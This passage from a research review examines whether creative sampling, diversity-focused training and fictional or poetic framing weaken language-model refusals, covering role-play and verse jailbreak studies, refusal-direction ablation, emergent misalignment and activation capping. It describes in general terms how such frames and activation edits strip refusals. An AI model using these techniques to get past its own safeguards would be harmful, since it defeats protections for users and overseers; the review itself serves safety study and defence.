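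A temperature of 2 is also high for creative work. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 1.4 in their poetry tests, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the temperature to get more varied characters sharply reduced quality. Newer sampling methods keep text coherent at higher temperatures by ruling out the least likely words, so the problem could become more common as writers adopt these methods.

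#### Checking for a refusal first

Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy. The system first generates the opening of the model's most likely reply. If the opening matches a known way of refusing, the system completes the reply and returns it. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples a new reply at the high temperature.

This treats the two kinds of variety differently. The decision to refuse comes from the model's most likely reply, while the text of a story still comes from the full high-temperature distribution. The table shows the share of refusals that survived at a temperature of 2 on WildJailbreak, one of three sets of test prompts:

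| Model | Ordinary sampling | With the refusal check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.69% | 95.22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.04% | 97.46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.98% | 96.14% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94.91% | 99.13% |

Across all seven models and three sets of prompts, the average rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model would normally answer still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling, and the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for those prompts. Most of the loss in refusals from this way of increasing variety is therefore avoidable.

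The check preserves only the refusals a model already makes. If a fictional frame makes compliance the model's most likely response, the check doesn't help. It also preserves mistaken refusals, so if the model refuses to write a harmless murder scene at a low temperature, it will refuse at a high one too.

### Asking for several answers

Verbalized Sampling gets more varied answers from a model without changing its weights or the sampling temperature. The user asks for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and can ask for unlikely ones. For example, a model that tells the same joke whenever it is asked for one has to produce others when asked for five.

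In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Verbalized Sampling raised the variety of creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. After preference optimisation, Tulu 3's poems kept about 67% of the pretrained model's variety with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 24% when the user asked for one poem at a time. So changing the request can recover some of the variety that seems lost after post-training.

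Verbalized Sampling's gains may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model was asked for one at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for a plain list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. The gap was larger for stories, where a plain list scored 2.76 and Verbalized Sampling 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling performed about as well as asking for many answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 76.3% of them in up to 100 tries with a plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

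Zhang and colleagues also tested safety and report that the method didn't reduce it. That is plausible, because the method doesn't change the weights and a model can decline a request for five harmful answers as easily as a request for one. But if four answers are harmless and the fifth gives real help with a harmful request, the reply as a whole is harmful, and a test that averages over the five would hide most of the problem.

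This result is evidence against the claim that any increase in variety weakens refusals. It may not apply when a developer trains a model to be more varied, because training changes the weights that produce refusals.

### Training on rare answers

Ordinary preference training, in the common form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. It makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Developers often take the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the training method but chooses the pairs differently:

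1. Generate many replies to a prompt and score their quality with a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings.
2. Put the replies near the top score in one group and those near the bottom score in another. A threshold, ρ, sets how wide each group is, as a percentage of the range of scores.
3. Prefer the rarest reply in the top group and reject the most common reply in the bottom group.

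Suppose four story openings score 9, 8.5, 3 and 2, and the 8.5 and the 2 are unusual. Ordinary training would teach the model to prefer the 9 to the 2. With ρ at 20%, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups each cover 1.4 points of the seven-point range. DivPO therefore trains the model to prefer the unusual 8.5 to the familiar 3, which teaches it to avoid clichés as well as bad writing.

Lanchantin and colleagues applied DivPO to Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked the original model to invent people, it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Across names, cities and jobs, 24% of its answers were distinct. Ordinary preference training, using new replies generated throughout training, cut that share to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54%.

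For stories, they trained models to suggest five keywords for a title, then had the original Llama write a paragraph from each set of keywords:

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary preference training | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

At 30%, the stories are more varied than the original model's and almost as good. At 50%, quality falls noticeably.

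Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety and quality but not refusals, so DivPO's effect on refusals is unknown. The risk probably depends on whether the training prompts include harmful requests. When a safety-trained model gets a harmful request, its rare reply is the one that complies. Suppose refusals score 9, a rare harmful answer scores 6 and the worst reply scores 2. With ρ at 30%, the top group starts at 6.9 and excludes the harmful answer. With ρ at 50%, it starts at 5.5, and DivPO would train the model to prefer the harmful answer. A developer could avoid this by using DivPO only on harmless prompts, although the effect might still spread to harmful ones.

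The story experiment also suggests a safer arrangement. The DivPO model supplied only keywords, and the original model wrote every story. A developer could therefore get more varied ideas from one model and leave the writing and any refusals to another whose safety training is intact.

Developers could also make variety adjustable. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce varied answers on demand and reports that this preserves variety during later training in mathematics and coding. If the same control worked for fiction, developers could increase variety for stories and keep it low elsewhere.

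### Rewarding novelty and surprise

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, train for several parts of creativity at once. Their method, CrPO, uses ordinary preference pairs but gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred reply is creative:

weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

Diversity is a reply's average distance in meaning from other preferred replies to the same prompt. Novelty is how far apart in meaning the reply's words are from one another, compared with the same measure for those other replies. Surprise is how improbable the reply is according to another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a developer sets the λ values to choose which scores to emphasise. If one preferred reply totals 2.4 and another totals 0.8, the first reply's pair counts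 three times as much in training.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models trained on 42,058 pairs of human answers to creativity tests scored higher on novelty, diversity and surprise than GPT-4o and other commercial models of the time. Human judges also generally preferred sentence completions from the Llama model trained for all three qualities to those from the original model, a version with ordinary preference training, and GPT-4o.

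This is the most direct available test of whether training for novelty weakens refusals, but Ismayilzada and colleagues don't report refusal rates from before or after training. They report noticing that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic replies, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. They warn against using the models where safety is critical and say it is still unclear how to optimise for creativity while preserving safeguards.

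The observation is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that novelty is the cause. The full dataset includes answers to tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for harmful ideas. If some of those answers were among the preferred replies, the models learned from harmful examples, and training on the same answers without rewarding novelty might have had a similar effect.

The surprise score could make such examples more influential. Ismayilzada and colleagues calculated it with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, which has had safety training. Such a model would probably assign harmful replies a low probability, so they would get high surprise scores and more weight. A developer could remove harmful replies before calculating the scores, or give them a weight of zero.

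Ismayilzada and colleagues already have most of the models needed to settle this. They trained one copy of the original model without creativity weights and others weighted for diversity, novelty or surprise alone, all on the same preference pairs. A researcher could give the original model and all these copies the same harmful requests. If the copy without creativity weights lost as many refusals as the others, the cause would be the training data or the fine-tuning. If only the copy trained for surprise lost more refusals than the unweighted copy, the likely cause would be how CrPO measures surprise. A similar extra loss in the copies trained for novelty and diversity would be much better evidence that rewarding creativity weakens refusals, especially if it persisted after the harmful examples were removed.

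## What a fictional or poetic frame changes inside the model

If a model refuses a request in plain prose but answers it inside a story, the story may have kept the model from detecting the harm, or the model may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's internal activations.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, points out that the two failures need different remedies and that refusal rates don't show which one occurred. The paper describes an attempt to distinguish them by reading the model's activations, but the result was withdrawn.

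Mismatched generalisation, one of the two explanations from 2023, covers a model that fails to detect harm in a story. If the model detects the harm and answers anyway, the cause may be competing objectives, the other explanation, or safety training may have taught it to refuse harmful requests only in the kinds of prompt the training covered. In that last case, more training examples in story form could still fix the problem.

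### Separate signals for harm and refusal

At every layer, a model represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which work like the coordinates of a point. To find the direction for a trait, researchers average the points for prompts that have the trait and subtract the average for prompts that don't. They can then shift the activations along that direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

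Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless ones. But the direction might represent harm, or only the decision to refuse.

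Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two separately. (This is a different team from the one that fine-tuned 95 characters.) They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers. The informative cases were the models' mistakes:

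| Mistake | At the end of the request, activations resemble | At the end of the prompt, activations resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Other harmful requests | Other answered requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Other harmless requests | Other refused requests |

Pushing activations along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

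The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction represents harm, because a direction that only produced refusals would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly". The "No" is harder to interpret because it is the correct answer for a harmless request but also a word that models use to refuse. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words.

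Later studies found similar separations between the harm and refusal directions in other models. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found at most 0.10 in a multilingual model, which detected harm fairly evenly across languages but refused unevenly. These low figures are weak evidence by themselves, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular. Differences in what the two directions do are better evidence that they are separate.

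Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that only some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. *HARC* (2026), however, reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer. Role-play could follow either pattern, so it needs its own test.

### The harm signal under role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested role-play on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart for each that kept the topic, grammar and requested format but dropped the harmful goal. For example, a request for a guide to shoplifting might become one for a guide to preventing it. They gave the models both versions, without a frame and inside four role-play frames.

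The frames almost eliminated refusals. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests but 0% to 10.4% of the framed ones, depending on the model and benchmark.

To track the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activations for benign requests from the average for harmful ones. They measured this contrast over the words of the request and again at the start of the answer, meaning the markers that the model reads just before it writes its first word. If **r** is the contrast for plain requests and **d** is the contrast for framed requests, the projection score is

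score = (**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

The numerator is the inner product of the two contrasts, which multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. The denominator is the squared length of **r**. A score of 1 means the signal is as strong as it was without the frame, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along the original direction.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. If plain harmful requests average (4, 6) and plain benign ones average (1, 2), the reference contrast is (3, 4). If the averages inside the frame are (2.6, 3.8) and (2, 3), the framed contrast is (0.6, 0.8). The score is

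(0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 5 / 25 = 0.2

so only a fifth of the signal remains.

Here the contrast shrank but kept its direction. A score can also fall because the contrast changes direction. A framed contrast of (4, −3) is as long as (3, 4) but perpendicular to it, so it scores 0. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost all information about which requests are harmful.

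These are the average scores on AdvBench in the last quarter of each model's layers. They compare requests that the model stopped refusing inside the frame with requests that it still refused:

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | At the answer, refusal lost | At the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
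| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | None kept | 0.067 | None kept |

Measured at the request, about three-quarters or more of the signal remains, and the score is similar whether or not the model goes on to refuse. At the start of the answer, little of the signal remains. The score there is two to three times higher when the model still refuses, but it is only about 0.3, so the frames greatly weaken the signal even when the model refuses.

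Most of the drop at the start of the answer comes from the contrast getting shorter. Where refusal was lost, the contrast at the start of the answer was only 17% to 29% as long as it was without the frame, compared with 88% to 99% at the request. Its direction at the start of the answer also changed, with a cosine similarity to the original contrast of 0.29 to 0.53.

The same pattern appeared on HarmBench and in a test of one frame on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. In the Llama test, the score for requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance, averaged over all layers, was 0.741 at the request and 0.067 at the start of the answer. Qwen3 still gave harmful help with about nine in ten framed requests even when allowed to reason before answering.

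#### Whether this amounts to recognising harm

These results suggest that the models detect the harm but fail to act on it, though several features of the study make that less certain. A language model processes text from left to right, so text after a request can't change the activations at the request itself. This partly guarantees that the signal survives. Chowdhury, Chang and Li acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown that information fails to pass from the request to the answer.

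The contrast also captures any other difference between the harmful and benign requests, including their vocabulary. Nobody independently checked the benign counterparts, and at least one of them was still harmful. The test in which models had to say whether a prompt could cause harm gives better evidence that they represent harm itself, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues ran it on plain requests.

The plain prompts also began with a standing instruction to be helpful, which the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma received no such instruction in either case and showed the same pattern, so the missing instruction can't be the whole explanation.

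A more serious limitation for the question of creativity is that the frames assigned professional roles, such as analyst or historian, and asked for reports instead of stories, so a model writing a novel might behave differently. In a separate experiment on three of the models, the assigned role alone raised harmful compliance only from 13.9% to 17.7%, while the complete frames raised it to 80.2%. This is further evidence against the simplest version of the shared-capacity argument.

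#### Restoring the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li then tested whether the weakened signal causes the lost refusals. They left the prompt unchanged and added the missing part of the contrast back to the activations at the start of the answer. With the best settings on AdvBench, Llama again refused 100% of the requests it had stopped refusing, under all four frames. Gemma refused between 92% and 100%, and Qwen2.5 between 71% and 100%. In Qwen3, refusals rose by at least 99 percentage points under two frames but by 0.2 points under a third.

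So the activations at the start of the answer influence refusal. The recovery rates are probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the missing signal, choose the settings and measure the effect. They also tested the repair only on harmful requests, so the results don't show how it would affect harmless role-play.

Another experiment did include harmless requests. The researchers shifted the activations towards their average when one part of the frame, the scenario, was absent. They then tested the change on 258 pairs of requests that they had set aside:

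| Model | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

A general push towards refusal restores safety but also leads models to refuse harmless role-play. Gemma became safer mainly by refusing nearly everything. Llama's refusals of benign requests rose by more than half as much as its refusals of harmful ones. Qwen3 refused almost no additional benign requests, but its compliance with harmful requests also fell the least.

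A narrower change worked much better in Llama. Attention heads are components that combine information from different parts of the text. At the start of the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in a single layer with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. Random groups of heads without any of these three had no comparable effect.

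The harmless role-play was poor even before the change, so the apparent separation is weak evidence that the method would preserve good fiction. Only 14.3% of Llama's original replies to benign requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge rated 31.4% as harmful, although the requests were benign. The method also needs the model's outputs for the same request without the scenario, much as Han and colleagues' training needs a teacher that is given the plain request.

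The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but when they tested this, the effect changed with the wording of the instructions. It is still unclear whether these heads are involved in role-play in general.

### Truth under role-play

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. They used 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then applied it to false claims the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

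When prompted to be a character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character moved the character's false beliefs up by only 0.05 on a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended those beliefs just 14.2% of the time.

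A more intensive form of character training moved the beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62.3% of the time. The largest shift was 0.28, for false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

So a model can speak as Darwin while its activations still mark his errors as false, much as a novelist can write a character's mistaken opinions. This fits the role-play results, in which activations at the request also keep much of the harm signal. But Sturgeon and colleagues measured truth, not harm, and they note that their probe might track how plausible a statement sounds. Representing truth accurately also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse, since ordinary role-play fine-tuning made Llama-3-8B refuse far less often. A separate measure,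 the Assistant Axis, tracks how far a model has moved from its default assistant character.

### What verse changes

Unlike role-play frames, verse changes the wording of the harmful request, so the model may lose the harm signal at the request itself. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen3-14B to find out why verse weakens refusals. Their team includes Bisconti and Prandi, who led the earlier poetry study.

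Researchers gave the model 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 versions in verse. The verse raised the share of unsafe replies from 10.4% to 46.9%. They then studied the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. For each prompt, they reduced these weights to 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of the reply's first 50 tokens, four groups of layers and six kinds of text in the prompt, such as figurative language, technical terms and punctuation.

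Simple classifiers used these numbers to predict whether the prompt was in verse and whether the reply would be unsafe:

| Prediction | Prompts | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | All | 98.5% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe reply | Prose | 67.3% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe reply | Verse | 65.8% | 53% |

More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety. The attention patterns that distinguished verse from prose were also mostly different from those that predicted an unsafe reply.

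Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that a failure to recognise poetry does not explain why these jailbreaks succeed. That is probably right, but the 98.5% result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests, and punctuation, which included line breaks, was the most useful clue. A classifier could use these differences to separate poems from prose even if the model had no concept of a poem.

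They also describe the model's handling of verse as largely independent of its detection of harmful content, but their experiment can't establish this. Every prompt asked for something harmful, so the classifiers could learn to predict only what the model would do, not whether it had detected the harm. Testing for detection would require harmless poems as well.

No single poetic device explained the effect. The researchers added or removed devices such as rhyme, metre and alliteration, using 30 pairs of prompts for each test. The safety verdict changed in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme moved 5 of 30 poems towards refusal, but with so few poems, the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. The study doesn't report a comparison with rewording that left the poetic devices alone, so rewording itself might have caused some of the changes.

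Vocabulary affected refusals more than poetic form did. The model's refusals seemed to depend partly on explicit words that it had learned to associate with harm, and poems contained fewer of them. Adding a lot of figurative language to one example made no difference to safety. So the weakness looks more like a gap in safety training than a result of the ability to understand or write good poetry, although the model could still have recognised the harm from the poem's meaning.

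The evidence comes from one model with its reasoning turned off. Attention is also indirect evidence, because researchers disagree about how well it explains a model's behaviour and later computations can transform what it passes on. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that safety-related signals may lie mostly in those later computations. A researcher could test whether verse hides the harm by applying Chowdhury, Chang and Li's method to matched harmful and harmless poems. A low score at the request would suggest that the model has lost the signal it uses for plain requests. A high score at the request but a low one at the start of the answer would suggest that refusals fail for verse in the same way as for role-play.

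### What each position gains

The role-play results partly support the view that the conflict is inherent. The models already have a signal of the harm, but something about the frame seems to weaken its influence, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. Teaching them to recognise harm in more settings may therefore not solve the problem. Still, the conflict is inherent only if nobody can restore the signal's influence without damaging role-play. The experiment on Llama's attention heads suggests that a precise enough change might avoid most of the damage, although showing this would require better role-play prompts.

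This evidence gives more support to the view that refusal and creative skill can be separated. If harm and refusal are different signals, developers can try to strengthen the link between them without making the model worse at following a frame. *HARC* fine-tunes models to couple the two signals and reports better safety with no loss of general capability, though this doesn't show that the models still write well. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence from a different kind of rewording, where adding back the missing internal difference restored refusal in 12 of 13 selected cases.

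Developers could also read the harm signal directly, as Anthropic's probe does when it screens conversations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from a model's own harm signal and tested it on jailbreaks that use persuasion. In Qwen2 it caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harm signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. If role-play fine-tuning changes the signal as little, such a detector could still work on a model that had stopped refusing many harmful requests.

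The harm direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent across them. This is the most relevant finding for the view that whether creative ability weakens refusals depends on the kind of harm. It means a model might distinguish a villain's threat from a weapon recipe but use much the same mechanism to refuse both. Training it to write the threat could then weaken its refusal of the recipe. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why fine-tuning on unsafe content in one area can weaken safety in others, but they haven't tested it.

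Models may also differ in what makes them refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal seemed to depend on harm in two of the four models and on broader moral content in a third. The evidence for the fourth was unclear. A model that refuses because of moral content in general might reject a harmless scene about cruelty.

A detector that measures the harm signal at the request would work better for dangerous instructions than for threats and insults. A strong signal at a villain's threat might mean only that the model has understood the villain, so blocking the threat would stop harmless fiction.

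## Taking on a character and leaving the default assistant

A model that plays a character well has to stop sounding like the default assistant. If the shared-capacity argument is right, the same internal change also makes it more willing to give harmful help. If separate changes are responsible, a model could sound very different from its usual self and still refuse. Researchers can now test this by measuring how far a model has moved from its default persona.

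### Measuring distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this distance in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compiled 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to oracle and ghost, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. For each role, they followed these steps:

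1. Write five different instructions to play the role and ask all 240 questions under each, which gives 1,200 answers.
2. Have another language model judge whether each answer plays the role fully, partly or not at all, and discard the last group.
3. Average the model's activations over all the words of the remaining answers, keeping full and partial performances separate. Each average is a role vector.

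They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from each model as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

axis = average activations as the assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

A response's position on the axis is its projection, which is the inner product of its activations with the axis scaled to length one. A high projection means the model is close to its default assistant.

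Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without telling the procedure which one was the assistant. It turned out to be close to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. These are the five roles at each end of that direction:

| Model | Far from the assistant | Near the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | Engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
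| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

Poet was also among the five roles least like the default assistant in Gemma and Qwen. So the roles a novelist or game designer might want tend to be very different from the assistant, while the roles similar to it suit office work.

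The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end, its descriptions of a speaker mentioned creativity, curiosity and open-mindedness less often. Pushing pretrained Gemma the same way mainly reduced mentions of outgoing and anxious traits, so the link between the assistant and low creativity may not hold for every model.

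### Distance and harmful answers

To test whether distance from the assistant predicts harm, Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model a role, asked an unrelated question and recorded the projection of the answer. In the second, they asked a harmful question. They combined 275 roles with ten opening questions to make 2,750 openings, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions.

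The further a model had moved from the default assistant in the first turn, the more harmful answers it tended to give in the second. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Models that stayed near the default assistant very rarely gave harmful answers.

This is evidence of a link, but most of the variation comes from something else. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This can happen because the projection is only one of thousands of coordinates. If a second coordinate measured cruelty, an angel at (2, −6) and a demon at (2, 6) would have the same projection on the axis but very different characters.

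The correlation may also depend on which characters are far from the assistant. Zealots and narcissists were among the least assistant-like roles in Gemma and Llama. If unpleasant characters are more common among such roles, distance would predict harm even if moving away from the assistant had no effect of its own. Because the correlation pools all 275 roles, it doesn't show whether a kindly bard is riskier than a reviewer. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned characters also suggest that the choice of character matters, since training on villains reduced refusals far more than training on a compassionate queen.

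Lu and colleagues then changed the models' activations directly. They used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply. These jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without the character. Pushing the activations towards the assistant substantially reduced harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an extremist who wants to disrupt polluting businesses, suggested organising boycotts instead of sabotage.

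Pushing the models away from the default assistant increased harmful answers only slightly. If leaving the assistant and becoming willing to do harm were the same property, the increase should have been larger, although the jailbreaks already worked so often that harmful answers had little room to increase.

#### Protective features and harmful ones

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4o. The researchers caused emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about a narrow topic. To compare the models before and after this training, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that often correspond to recognisable ideas.

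Some features associated with malicious characters had become stronger, and some associated with giving helpful explanations had become weaker. The feature that weakened most was especially active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model. GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when the researchers turned this feature down, and as clear, neutral and practical when they turned it up.

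Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models did little to misalign the original model. The malicious-character features could make a model either more or less misaligned. OpenAI therefore suggests that the assistant features protect against misalignment, while the malicious ones cause it. If so, a model could become more whimsical by losing some of its assistant character without becoming malicious.

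This is strong evidence against treating the two as one property, but it is less reassuring about refusals because OpenAI measured whether models were malicious on their own initiative. In a harmful request, the user supplies the bad intention, so a model that loses its protection might do harm without becoming malicious itself.

### Writing for someone and writing as someone

Ordinary users rarely assign a character and then ask about ransomware, so Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in longer conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject and tracked the projection of every reply.

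The models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further out in conversations about emotional problems and about whether an AI has experiences. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. It depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

Requests to edit or refine a text kept a model close to the default assistant, while requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, moved it away. A model can evidently help with much writing as the assistant, but more literary requests seem to require a move away from it. The averages cover whole sets of conversations, so they could hide a few writing sessions that drifted far. The harm experiment used assigned roles instead of requests for a voice, so it is unclear whether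 a model writing as an ironic narrator is any more likely to give harmful help.

Asking for practical information can also return a model to its default assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who sells inside information. Its projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, it returned to the assistant's normal range and refused a request for help with a fake passport about half the time, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. This is a single case, and the model had already given harmful help by then, but it suggests that asking for instructions within a story may counteract the effect of asking the model to play a character.

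In Lu and colleagues' tests, coding kept models near the default assistant, but longer sessions may be less stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. A single anchoring message largely restored the assistant's normal manner. The drift was mainly in how models described themselves and in their tone, and a change of tone need not weaken refusals.

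### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy for drift is activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a set level. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer, **v** is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the threshold, the rule is

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Suppose the projection **h** · **v** is 2 and the threshold is 5. The minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3 units of **v** and raises the projection to 5. If the projection were 8, the minimum would be 0 and the activations would not change. This "cap" is a lower limit, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) more accurately calls it a floor.

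The rule changes only the component along the axis. Raising the first coordinate from 2 to 5 for both the angel and the demon in the earlier example would move them to (5, −6) and (5, 6), leaving their difference in cruelty unchanged at that layer. Capping might therefore keep much of a character while restoring the assistant's influence. The change would still affect later layers, so its effect on the finished text has to be measured.

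Lu and colleagues applied capping to every token in several neighbouring layers: 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold at about the average projection of the default assistant. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning |
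| GSM8K | School mathematics |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence |

Capping is far from a complete defence. Jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without it, so a 60% relative reduction would still leave harmful answers to about 26% to 35% of them. When there was no jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of questions. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the combination of safety and performance could be somewhat worse on new ones.

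None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play. EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, comes closest. Lu and colleagues included it because they suspected that capping might harm softer skills, but a model can understand emotions well and still write dull fiction. If capping made stories worse, these benchmarks would probably not show it.

The threshold is somewhat concerning because bards and ghosts lie far from the assistant, so a floor at the assistant's average would probably affect almost everything they say. In the conversation with the inside-information broker, the capped Qwen was still willing to take the role but refused harmful requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives. This is the desired combination, but one conversation about finance doesn't show whether the broker was still a convincing character.

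No later study appears to have compared fiction or role-play quality with and without capping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* reuses the method, but to stop models from gaming their tests.

### What the assistant's influence does to fiction

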